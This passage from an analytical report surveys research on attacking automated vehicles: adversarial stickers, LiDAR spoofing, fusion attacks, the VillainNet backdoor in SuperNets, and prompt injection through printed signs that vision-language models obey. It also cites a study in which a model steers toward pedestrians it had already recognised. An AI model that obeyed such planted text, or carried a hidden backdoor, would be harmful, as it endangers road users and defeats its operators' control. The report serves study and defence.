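| Employee of the manufacturer or a supplier | Yes, with the right access | Yes | On test vehicles | Yes |

Secrecy hinders an attacker who owns the car but does little to stop an employee. It is irrelevant to a passer-by with a traffic cone, who only has to place the cone and can target any robotaxi that comes along. Marchiori and colleagues make a related point, that simply disrupting a highly automated car is easier than causing one particular misreading. Attackers can also share the work. If an owner privately discovers that an object misleads the car and publishes a picture of it, a passer-by can use the object without the owner's skill.

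## Laboratory attacks on cameras, LiDAR and trained networks

Most public evidence on how to design objects that mislead cars comes from laboratories, where researchers often have the network's parameters, choose the scene and can repeat a trial many times. They have fooled cameras, LiDAR units and the networks behind them, often in more than 90% of attempts. Far fewer have measured whether a vehicle then crashed, braked or left its lane.

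### How researchers find an adversarial example

A network that recognises road signs gives every category a score and reports the category with the highest one. During training, a program compares the scores with the right answer, computes a number for the error (called the loss) and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. To find an adversarial example, researchers keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss. If x is the image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss, they look for the change δ that makes

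L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible, while no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. If they want one particular mistake, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, they minimise the loss for that wrong label instead.

An attacker with white-box access can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker raises the loss. Tiny changes chosen this way can add up to a large effect. If an image has 40,000 pixel values and changing any one of them by a single unit moves the loss by 0.001, changing them all in the harmful direction raises the loss by 40. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the loss typically moves by about 0.2. This is why a network can cope well with random noise and still fail on a deliberately altered image.

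Printing, weather and the camera can all distort a change made to a real sign, whereas a change to a digital image file reaches the network exactly as calculated. From far away the sign covers only a few pixels, so fine detail disappears. The viewing angle also changes as the car approaches, and the sign's colours shift between sun and shade. Researchers therefore search for a single change that raises the network's average loss over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. The resulting patterns tend to be larger and bolder than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to notice, so researchers often disguise them as graffiti, dirt or advertising.

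### Stickers, light and printed patterns

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration on a real sign. The team had white-box access to a sign classifier and searched for a pattern of black and white stickers that would make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They put the stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it under laboratory conditions, and then filmed it from a moving car. The classifier misclassified the sign as intended in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames. It did not control the car, so the experiment could not show whether a vehicle would have driven past the sign.

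A classifier receives a picture of one sign, but a car's detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, so an attacker has less control over the detector's input. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes later attacks that dealt with this problem. One, called ShapeShifter, made a detector consistently report altered stop signs as other objects under physical conditions. Other teams hid a car from a detector with a printed patch on its hood and designed patches that hide pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at once.

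Some attacks change only the light. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone review, a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the network read it as 80 km/h. This attack depends on bright sunlight. Another attack, GhostStripe, exploits the fact that many cameras record an image row by row. It uses rapidly changing light that looks steady to a person but leaves stripes across the sign in the recorded image. Other researchers have designed patches that look harmless by day and reflect a car's headlights at night.

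The survey places these methods in a wider scheme of three attack surfaces (data, model and input) and eight attack vectors. One vector is evasion, which means altering an input while the model is in use. The others are data poisoning, stealing data, copying a model, corrupting its logic, working out whether a record was in the training data, reading secrets from physical side effects such as power use, and intercepting messages. Several of these matter on the road mainly as preparation for other attacks. For example, an attacker who copies a model can then run a white-box search on the copy.

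Access to the parameters is also becoming less important. Gupta and Passerone cite an attack that used only a model's final answers, without confidence scores, to find a single object that misled seven networks for three-dimensional data. In another attack, AdvRoad, posters that blend into the road surface made several camera networks detect obstacles that weren't there. These results weaken the case for relying on secrecy, but an attack on a published network and dataset doesn't show that a particular car would fail.

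Robust training, the most direct defence against adversarial examples, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to give the right answer even when somebody has searched for the worst small change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018) provides a standard measurement of its effect, using small photographs of everyday objects. A normally trained network correctly classified about 95% of unaltered images but only about 4% of attacked ones. After robust training, the figures were about 87% and 46%. In a car, the extra errors on unaltered images would occur every day, whereas attacks may be rare.

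The result also holds only for the kind of change included in training, which here was small changes to each pixel. Engineers would need to train separately for a bold sticker or a stripe of light.

### How LiDAR can report something that is not there

A LiDAR unit sends out a short pulse of laser light and measures how long the reflection takes to return. The distance is

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, t is the measured time, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A reflection from an object 30 metres away returns after 0.2 millionths of a second. An error of one billionth of a second moves the measured point by 15 centimetres. The unit repeats this in many directions and produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that a network then groups into cars, people and other objects.

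A LiDAR sensor generally can't identify the source of a light pulse, so an attacker who sends one at the right moment may make it record a point where nothing exists. Enough false points in the right arrangement make the network report an object. False light can also hide a real object by displacing its points, so too few remain in place for the network to recognise it. An invented obstacle can make a car brake needlessly, perhaps with traffic close behind, while a hidden one can make the car drive into it.

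Early experiments did not show whether the attack would work on a vehicle at normal speed, when the attacker has to keep the light on a small moving sensor. Researchers have since tested it on a car running a widely used self-driving program. They started the attack from 110 metres away while the car drove at 60 km/h, and in at least 96% of attempts they kept an object hidden until the car was 20 metres from it.

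At 60 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop under hard braking. If the object reappears when the car is any closer than that, the car probably can't avoid it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 120 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop, and the attacker would have to start from much farther away or the attack would fail sooner. The attacker also needs specialised equipment and a clear line of sight to the sensor. The 96% figure refers to the loss of an object from LiDAR data, and a camera in the same car might still have detected it.

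*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines attacks that need no electronics because they use mirrors to redirect the LiDAR sensor's own pulses. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits an object and returns by the same route, the sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. It therefore places a point behind the mirror, in what may be empty space. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from an obstacle so that none return from it. Engineers can vary the sensor's timing unpredictably to make false pulses harder to time, but this doesn't help against mirrors because the returning pulses are the sensor's own.

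An attacker can also exploit missing points. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a gap behind it called a LiDAR shadow, and some networks have learned to treat such gaps as evidence of an object. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created shadows without the objects and reported results at distances from 1 to 14 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in about a second, so a false detection that close could cause emergency braking. The team also built a defence, BB-Validator, and reported that it succeeded against this attack in 100% of cases while object detection remained accurate. An attacker who knows about the validator could look for a shadow, or a few added points, that passes its test.

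### Changing what the sensor looks through

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" on sensor optics at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security and privacy run by the computing association USENIX. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) explains that the attacker puts a particular kind of tape over the LiDAR unit or the camera. The attacker must touch the car, but Laskov notes that both sensors are accessible from outside and few owners regularly check them for tape.

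If a change of perspective shifts everything in a sensor's view one degree to the side, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres from its true position. At 100 metres the error is about 1.7 metres, half the width of many traffic lanes. The network could recognise a parked lorry correctly and still put it in the wrong lane. Robust training would probably do little against this, because it teaches a network to recognise objects and does not check whether the sensor is pointing in the right direction.

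In related experiments, researchers placed lenses in front of cameras to mislead networks that estimate distance from a single image. A lens changes an object's apparent size, which these networks use as a clue to distance. The researchers tested the lenses on a smartphone camera and an automated vehicle.

A car that compares its sensors over time has a good chance of noticing a constant shift, because every object in the taped sensor's view would be displaced relative to the other sensors' readings. Carmakers already need such comparisons to detect a camera that has been knocked out of alignment. The check would be weaker if the attacker altered the camera and the LiDAR in the same way, because both might then report the same wrong position. A stored map or the car's own motion could still reveal the error.

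Attackers can get to some vehicles much more easily than others. A private car may stand unattended all night, but a robotaxi in service usually has working cameras on every side and a company that inspects it. Tampering with a car requires physical access, but it affects one chosen vehicle wherever it goes, whereas an altered sign affects only cars that pass it.

### What sensor fusion and plausibility checks can stop

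Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensors, usually cameras and LiDAR. It stops many simple attacks because a false object in the LiDAR point cloud has no matching object in the camera image. Researchers at Duke University confirmed that earlier LiDAR attacks could not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion, then found a new attack that could.

The frustum attack works because a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. A car in the image could be small and near or large and far away. The positions that would match its outline form a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off, that extends away from the camera. The attacker adds false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car but at a different distance. The camera detects a car in the same direction as the LiDAR points, so the fusion software finds no contradiction and may accept the wrong distance.

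Gupta and Passerone report that the researchers tested three LiDAR-only systems and five that combined LiDAR with cameras, and that all eight were significantly vulnerable. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack as black-box and reports that it also evaded three specialised defences, CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher. ShadowCatcher checks whether a reported object leaves the gap in the LiDAR data that a solid object would. Such checks catch false objects that break a rule the engineers anticipated, but the frustum attack keeps the data consistent enough to pass.

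Other attacks fool both sensors with one object. Cao and colleagues designed a 3D-printed traffic cone, shaped to look damaged, that neither the camera nor the LiDAR software detected. In simulation, the car drove into it. Analysts who treat the two sensors' failures as independent when estimating risk would miss this attack, because the cone's shape makes both fail together.

Fusion also depends on timing. If LiDAR data arrives late, the software may combine an old point cloud with a new image. In experiments with delayed data, fusion software reported a pedestrian who was no longer there and missed one who was present, because it gave the LiDAR more weight than the camera. The software has to verify when each measurement was made, since better recognition by either sensor would not solve this problem.

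Cars can also share what they perceive, a technique called cooperative perception, so that one car learns about a pedestrian hidden behind another car. A dishonest participant can send false data. *From Threat to Trust* reports an attack, SOMBRA, that made objects disappear from a victim's view in 99% of attempts. It changed the shared data by less than 1% and required no knowledge of honest participants other than the victim. The paper also presents LUCIA, a defence that gives less weight to data that seems untrustworthy and succeeded against 94.93% of targeted attacks.

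Small falsifications are especially hard to detect. In experiments on shared perception, moving one reported object by about a metre stayed below the thresholds of existing consistency checks, yet a metre can determine whether a cyclist is beside the car's path or in it. Engineers could lower those thresholds, but the system would then start to reject correct data, because uncompromised cars also report slightly different positions for the same object.

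### VillainNet and the cost of finding a backdoor

Fusion and plausibility checks look for false inputs, but a backdoor is already in the network when the car leaves the factory, and an ordinary-looking mark on a sign can activate it. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors in SuperNets, large networks containing many smaller ones that share parameters. A car with a SuperNet could use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm and a faster one on a clear day. The SuperNet in the study can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

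A SuperNet's subnetworks share parameters, so when the researchers trained a SuperNet on altered images in the usual way, the backdoor spread to practically every subnetwork. A defender could have found it by testing almost any of them. VillainNet changes the training so that the backdoor works in a chosen subnetwork and weakens in those that differ from it. An attacker could then target the conditions in which a car uses that subnetwork, such as slow driving in a storm.

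The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker has to know the SuperNet's design and the rules the car uses to select a subnetwork, and also has to influence the training. The method changes how the training program calculates its error, so adding a few pictures to a dataset is not enough. The paper suggests three ways to carry out the attack: publishing a corrupted SuperNet that a company then downloads, working inside the company, or infecting its training computers. Downloading is plausible because training a SuperNet can take more than a thousand hours on graphics processors, so organisations often share finished ones. The researchers needed about 100 hours for their whole evaluation.

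The researchers used two SuperNets and two public image collections, one of everyday objects and one of German traffic signs. The trigger was a coloured square added to the picture. On the traffic signs, the attack's success rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%, depending on the target subnetwork. The headline rate, repeated in a press release from Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, is about 99%. The targeted subnetworks still classified 94% to 96% of normal signs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. The experiments used stored images and no vehicle.

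To estimate how much testing detection requires, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of twelve poisoned SuperNets and counted those in which the trigger worked unusually often. In the hardest case there were only four, so a defender choosing at random would test 250 on average before finding one. In the easiest case there were 67, and the average was 15. The mean across all twelve cases is 66, which is the source of the claim that checking takes 66 times as much work. A defender who wanted a 95% chance of finding the backdoor would have to test roughly three times as many subnetworks, or about 200 in a typical case.

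The estimate may be too low, because the researchers knew the trigger and could measure directly whether it worked. A defender has to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and existing detection methods sometimes miss a backdoor even when applied to the network that contains it.

But it may also be too high for a carmaker, which has no reason to choose subnetworks at random because it knows which ones its cars are programmed to use. If a car switches among twelve, the company can test those twelve and prevent the software from selecting any others. Georgia Tech's release describes the expanded search as infeasible, which is fair for all 10¹⁹ subnetworks but not for a short approved list. Limiting the list reduces flexibility, but a safety engineer would probably want a limit anyway, since nobody can test a car's behaviour in billions of configurations.

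### How often researchers measure what the vehicle does

An attack with a high success rate against a network can have very different effects on a vehicle. Suppose a camera records 30 frames as the car approaches a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign in 85% of them, independently in each frame. If the car stops after a single correct detection, it will miss the sign less than 1% of the time. If it needs five correct detections, it will miss the sign about half the time. In reality, neighbouring frames are similar, so errors come in runs and the calculation is harder. The result also depends on braking, speed and the other sensors' readings.

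For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 that traced attacks through to their effects on the vehicle's behaviour.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Database search | 9,748 |
| Selection by journal or conference | 1,125 |
| Reading titles | 83 |
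| Reading abstracts | 30 |
| Adding related papers through citations | 50 |
| Reading in full | 21 |

Of 50 papers that looked relevant, the reviewers excluded 29 after reading them. Some attacked only the sensor hardware, with no trained network involved. Others ran the attack on stored pictures, or on a real automated vehicle without reporting what the vehicle did afterwards. The remaining 21 measured vehicle behaviour. This last step is more informative than the overall ratio of 21 to 9,748 studies, which is misleading because the search terms were broad and the selection by journal or conference may have removed relevant work.

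Eighteen of the remaining 21 papers concern cars and three concern drones. Most of the attacks took place in simulators, and only four papers used black-box access to the model. Most papers targeted perception, one targeted planning, and none targeted the networks that locate a vehicle or control its movements. Only one paper reported collisions with pedestrians. Ten papers targeted systems that combine several kinds of sensors, so sensor fusion did not rule out a system-level attack, but nearly all ten needed white-box access.

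The experiments show that wrong outputs can lead to dangerous movements. In SlowTrack, false detections gave the tracking software so much extra work that it responded too late, and the simulated car crashed in 95% of trials. This supports the idea that an attacker can exploit a network's limited speed, although the attacker had to alter the images inside the car. In one of the drone studies, a small drone programmed to follow a person followed a printed image instead. In another, printed patches made drones hit objects, leave their route or stop in the air.

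Other attacks fool the network but don't change how the vehicle drives. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, who found that existing methods of hiding objects from a detector often had no effect on the whole driving system. The methods ignored physical facts such as where the camera sits and how quickly the car can brake. When Wang's team designed attacks that accounted for these facts, the success rate rose by about 70%. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to poor attack design, so engineers can't count on them as lasting protection.

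The taxonomy also warns against relying on secrecy, because nearly every attack worked without knowledge of the vehicle's wider software. But most attacks used the parameters of the network they targeted. Manufacturers that keep those parameters secret therefore remove the conditions under which most of the experiments succeeded, while hiding the rest of the software seems to achieve much less.

Researchers still run most tests of complete driving systems in simulation because it is cheaper and safer than a test track, according to an abstract by Tsuruoka and colleagues in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025). But a simulator reproduces only the light, lens flaws and sensor noise that its programmers included, and a physical attack can depend on those details. Tsuruoka and colleagues therefore built a test vehicle with open-source driving software and electronically controlled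 steering and brakes, which lets researchers record the network's output and the car's behavior in the same run. A few teams, including two in the taxonomy, have instead tested cars that anyone can buy.

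## Experiments with written signs that vehicles and drones obey

Some newer driving and flying systems can read a sign correctly and then follow its instructions, even though a stranger wrote them. Stickers on a stop sign exploit a different weakness by causing a neural network to misread the sign.

### Why a machine that reads can take orders from a sign

Engineers cannot write a rule or collect enough training examples for every unusual situation, such as a flooded lane or a worker holding up a handwritten board. Some hope to cover these cases with vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of images and text that can answer questions about a scene. A drone that must land immediately in an unfamiliar city could use such a model to pick out the safest-looking roof in a picture.

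A vision-language-action model also produces the movement. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes one for driving, Alpamayo, which takes in camera images, a text prompt and the car's recent path, then generates a line of reasoning and a trajectory.

In these models, a vision encoder converts the image into the same kind of numerical representation that the language model uses for words. The model therefore receives the operator's order and the words on a billboard as one input, and nothing in it reliably marks which one the model should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text into the material a language model processes so that the model treats it as an instruction.

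*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, an attacker with access to a computer changes the task order itself, for instance through a compromised task queue. In indirect injection, the attacker places text on a notice or label in the surroundings, which requires only a spot in the camera's view.

### How the CHAI team designed its signs

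*CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed study of such signs on vehicles. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, assumed an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or its computers and doesn't have the model's parameters, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle's maker gave it. This assumes a well-informed attacker, though the team argues that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation.

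The method has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases, the researchers insert each one into pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next proposals. In the second, a search program looks for the best combination of phrase and appearance, mainly colour. If f is the model, p its prompt, g(Iᵢ, π) the i-th picture with a sign of design π added, and yᵢ the answer the attacker wants, the program looks for the π that makes

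f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

true for as many pictures as possible.

A sign, like a sticker pattern, has to work from many viewpoints. Designing a separate sign for each landing picture raised success on those pictures from about 73% to 84%. On new pictures, those signs succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 71% for the general sign.

### Three tasks and a small car

In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a program called CloudTrack searched for a particular police car from the air, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car. Both tasks used images from simulators. The driving task used recorded street images from a public dataset. It tested DriveLM, a research method that asks a model a series of linked questions about six camera views before choosing an action.

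The models answering the questions were GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, whose parameters are public. Neither was a specialised driving model, so "success against DriveLM" means that a general-purpose model gave the attacker's answer to DriveLM's questions about still pictures.

The team also printed signs for a small robotic car in a hallway where a second vehicle blocked its way. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows cover pictures the team had not used to design the signs.

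| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving pictures without any sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points. A car that relied on this model would be dangerous even without an attacker. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without signs but followed them more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. If they are right, models that read better may also be easier to mislead, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

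Press reports gave slightly different numbers. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 81.8% for driving and 68.1% and 92% for unsafe drone landings. The driving figure matches the paper's result for GPT-4o on the pictures used to design the signs. The 68.1% appears in the paper's introduction, but the paper's results table gives 72.75% for the same model and task, so the lower number may come from an earlier version.

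The 92% comes from a separate test in a flight simulator, where a drone landed on the roof the model chose. Without a sign, the model always chose the clear roof over one strewn with debris. This test is closer to a system-level attack than the picture tests, but every run replayed one flight path over the same two roofs. For the small car, the researchers evaluated photographs from its camera and did not report how many times the car hit the obstacle.

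Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.75%. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. In one driving scene, the same word failed in one pair of colours but succeeded in another.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the model's answer, so an attacker could choose a language that most bystanders don't read. The paper illustrates this with single examples and gives no success rates by language.

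### The model recognised the pedestrians and followed the sign

In one street scene, GPT-4o first chose to brake because it might hit pedestrians or other vehicles. When the attacker's sign was in view, it chose to turn left, where people were crossing. Its answers to DriveLM's other questions still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals. In the hallway, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed.

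This is the study's most important result because it shows that the failure occurred after perception. Most of the laboratory attacks on cameras and LiDAR hide an object or make a false one appear, and a second sensor may expose the error. Here, the model had already reported the pedestrians, so confirming their positions with LiDAR would have given it no new information. LiDAR would help only if a separate program used its data to veto the model's decision. The model's explanations are weaker evidence than its changed decisions, because a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

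### Whether any vehicle on the road works this way

Carmakers and suppliers say they don't let a language model drive alone, but the public evidence for this is thin. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), a representative of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, said an attack using a written sign would matter only if a vehicle relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. In Mobileye's design, one system proposes a route, another checks it and a third provides a fallback. Mobileye also uses map data from other cars, so a new sign that other drivers have ignored would get less weight.

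An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car yet relied solely on a vision-language model to govern its behaviour. Mobileye has a commercial interest in defending its product, and neither source offered test results, but the CHAI experiments do not contradict either of them.

A language model can cause trouble even when it shares control with other systems. A collision check could stop a car from driving into pedestrians, but it probably wouldn't block an unnecessary stop or a detour. Drones may be more exposed because, according to Burbano and colleagues, several commercial controllers already allow off-the-shelf models to direct a drone.

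### Robots, newer models and the limits of the success rates

A later study, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), tested printed notes that had not been optimised for the attack. The researchers placed the notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the scene and asked three models for a plan, without moving the arm. The plan followed the note in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused the wrong plan.

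Generic labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked. Notes written as if from an operator or a safety system worked best. Giving the robot a clearer rule made GPT-4o and Gemini more vulnerable, apparently because a note could then replace the rule. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning before complying, which agrees with the CHAI result.

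Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the attacks' low success rate against Qwen mostly to the model overlooking the notes, and warn that a more conspicuous note might succeed. But this doesn't explain every failure, because they also counted that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may resist these attacks better. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), instructions hidden only in images succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against GPT-5.2, but those were office tasks on a Windows computer, and the rate may differ on a street. The Decoder reports that when attackers had ten attempts, they succeeded at least once against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in more than 30% of test cases. Every car that passes a roadside sign gives the attacker another attempt, so an attack with a low success rate per attempt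 can still eventually succeed.

Attackers may also need less preparation than the CHAI team assumed. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method that requires no queries to the target system. The paper reports tests on ten models in simulated and real settings.

However, a changed plan does not always lead to a changed action. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* that a robot can carry out an injected step only if the required objects exist, the preconditions hold and the surroundings allow it. The success rates for the robot arm's plans therefore probably overstate how often the arm would have carried out the injected steps.

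*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that altered text inputs degraded both the reasoning and the planned path of driving models that reason before they act, and increased safety-critical failures. It leaves attacks through the camera to future work, so it doesn't show how such a model would respond to a written roadside sign.

### Defences against text in the scene

The robot-arm study also tested three defences. The figures are the percentages of attacks that still succeeded.

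| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan follows the order | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Detecting and covering all text before the model gets the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all text worked perfectly because sorting fruit requires no reading. The same defence could make a car miss a diversion notice, and would prevent a warehouse robot from reading shelf labels. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defences.

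On a street, a defence therefore has to tell useful text from misleading text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows an unprotected model making both errors, turning right because of an advertisement and driving past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper also repeats the rooftop attack from CHAI, and its proposed defence, which compares the text with the rest of the scene, rejected the sign because there were people on the roof. This should work best when the sign contradicts something visible, so a false closure sign on an empty road might get past it.

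*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that, before planning, the system should decide whether the source of a text has the authority to change what the machine does, and label the text accordingly. A shop sign could then help a delivery robot find an address without being able to cancel the delivery. Burbano and colleagues say this is difficult in public places, where a car may have to follow instructions from a road worker it has never encountered and cannot authenticate. The car would have to infer the worker's authority from location, maps and the behaviour of other traffic.

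Engineers can also modify the vision encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies the parts of an encoder that let irrelevant words distort its representation of an image. It reports better answers after changing those parts without retraining. This should help when a label makes a model mistake one object for another, but probably less when the model reads an order correctly and follows it.

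### Vehicles with AI agents on board

Some proposed vehicles would contain AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over several steps, keep memories and use other software. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, analyse a design with two agents. A personal agent interprets what the passenger wants, and a driving strategy agent proposes manoeuvres. A fixed, rule-based safety check then examines each proposal for collisions, excessive acceleration and traffic violations. The fifteen threats they consider come from a list of threats to AI agents by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

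| What the attacker exploits | Threats |
|---|---|
| Memory and reasoning | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations (one invented detail leads to more errors); intent breaking (the agent misinterprets the user's goal); misaligned and deceptive behaviour |
| Tools and computing power | Tool misuse; unexpected remote code execution; resource overload |
| Identity, permissions and messages | Privilege compromise; identity spoofing; poisoned communication between agents; rogue agents; actions that nobody can trace |
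| People | Too many requests for human confirmation; users who deliberately play agents off against each other; agents that manipulate users |

An altered road sign can start a chain of errors in which the agents receive a false description of the scene, reason from it and propose a plan that fits it. The effects of memory poisoning can last longer than those of a sign, because a false entry in memory may influence later trips after the attacker has gone.

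Eslami and Yu ran two small case studies with the language model Llama 3.1. In the first, they added a false note about a minor fault to the personal agent's memory. Across eight scenarios, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even for urgent trips. In the second, false messages from roadside infrastructure reduced one target speed from about 90 km/h to 36 km/h, and another, in a residential area, from 45 km/h to 9 km/h.

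The safety check approved all these speeds because they were within its physical limits, although 36 km/h can be dangerous on a fast road. The studies measured proposed speeds rather than vehicle movement. The attacker also needed access to the memory or the message channel. A check that also compared the proposed speed with the mapped limit and the surrounding traffic would probably have caught the largest drops.

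## Tests on cars that are on sale

Many new cars have traffic-sign recognition, which uses a camera to detect speed limits, stop signs and similar signs and show them to the driver. It is easy to test, because anyone can put an altered sign beside a quiet road, drive past and watch the dashboard, but few researchers have done so. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that almost all earlier studies attacked academic neural networks, and that the few product tests each covered one car model, sometimes unnamed. Their study, released in September 2024 and presented at a security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of such attacks on commercial systems.

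### Four cars and three sticker attacks

The team, mostly from the University of California, Irvine, tested four car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models that included one they had not tested, without saying which.

The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from recognising a real sign. An outsider normally lacks the parameters of a carmaker's network, so the team chose the three published methods that had already hidden physical signs from networks without access to their parameters. One came from Eykholt and colleagues, whose stickers had fooled a stop-sign classifier in the laboratory. The team prepared the altered signs using two detectors of its own, then showed them to the cars. It counted an attack as failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

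An existing attack succeeded in 100% of trials against certain functions of certain cars, which made those products more vulnerable to this type of attack than the academic networks were. But that success did not carry over to other cars and other kinds of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than the team had expected from the literature. One of the three methods had already beaten a commercial system in its designers' own test, and that result didn't generalise either. A test of one car can therefore overstate or understate the risk to others.

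The university's more alarming press release, UC Irvine (2025), warns that cheap stickers could cause cars to ignore signs, brake suddenly or speed. In it, one of the researchers mentions Waymo's 150,000 weekly rides, although the study covered consumer cars. These effects could occur on a vulnerable car, but in the study's tests many combinations of car, sign and attack were not vulnerable in this way.

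### Signs that stay in the car's memory

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has finished responding, which normally means until it has passed the sign's position. In one test, the researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the car still had the sign stored 60 seconds later.

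The design makes sense for ordinary driving, since a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign and the sign leaves the picture shortly before the car reaches it. It also means that an attack to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an attack to make a false sign appear only has to succeed once.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect and store a sign. An attack that hides the sign must work every time, so with a 90% success rate at each chance, it succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so with a success rate of just 10%, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

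| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Showing a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Practically 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | Practically 100% |
| 90% | 12% | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Practically 100% |

Real moments aren't independent, because errors in neighbouring pictures tend to come in runs. If the 20 moments behaved like four independent groups, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment would succeed overall about 66% of the time, and a false sign with a 10% rate about 34%. When both attacks have the same success rate at each moment, these runs narrow the gap between them, but hiding a sign is never easier than faking one.

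Requiring two detections in a row before the car stores a sign would make false signs harder to plant. In the independent example, the 10% false sign would then succeed about 16% of the time instead of 88%. But the same rule would apply to real signs, so the 90% hiding attack would succeed about 84% of the time instead of 12%. The designers of the automated golf cart faced a similar choice when they considered braking only after several consecutive signals. Which setting is safer depends on the sign. Missing a stop sign at a busy junction is probably worse than stopping for one that isn't there, but on a motorway an unnecessary stop may be more dangerous.

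### Measuring success over a whole approach

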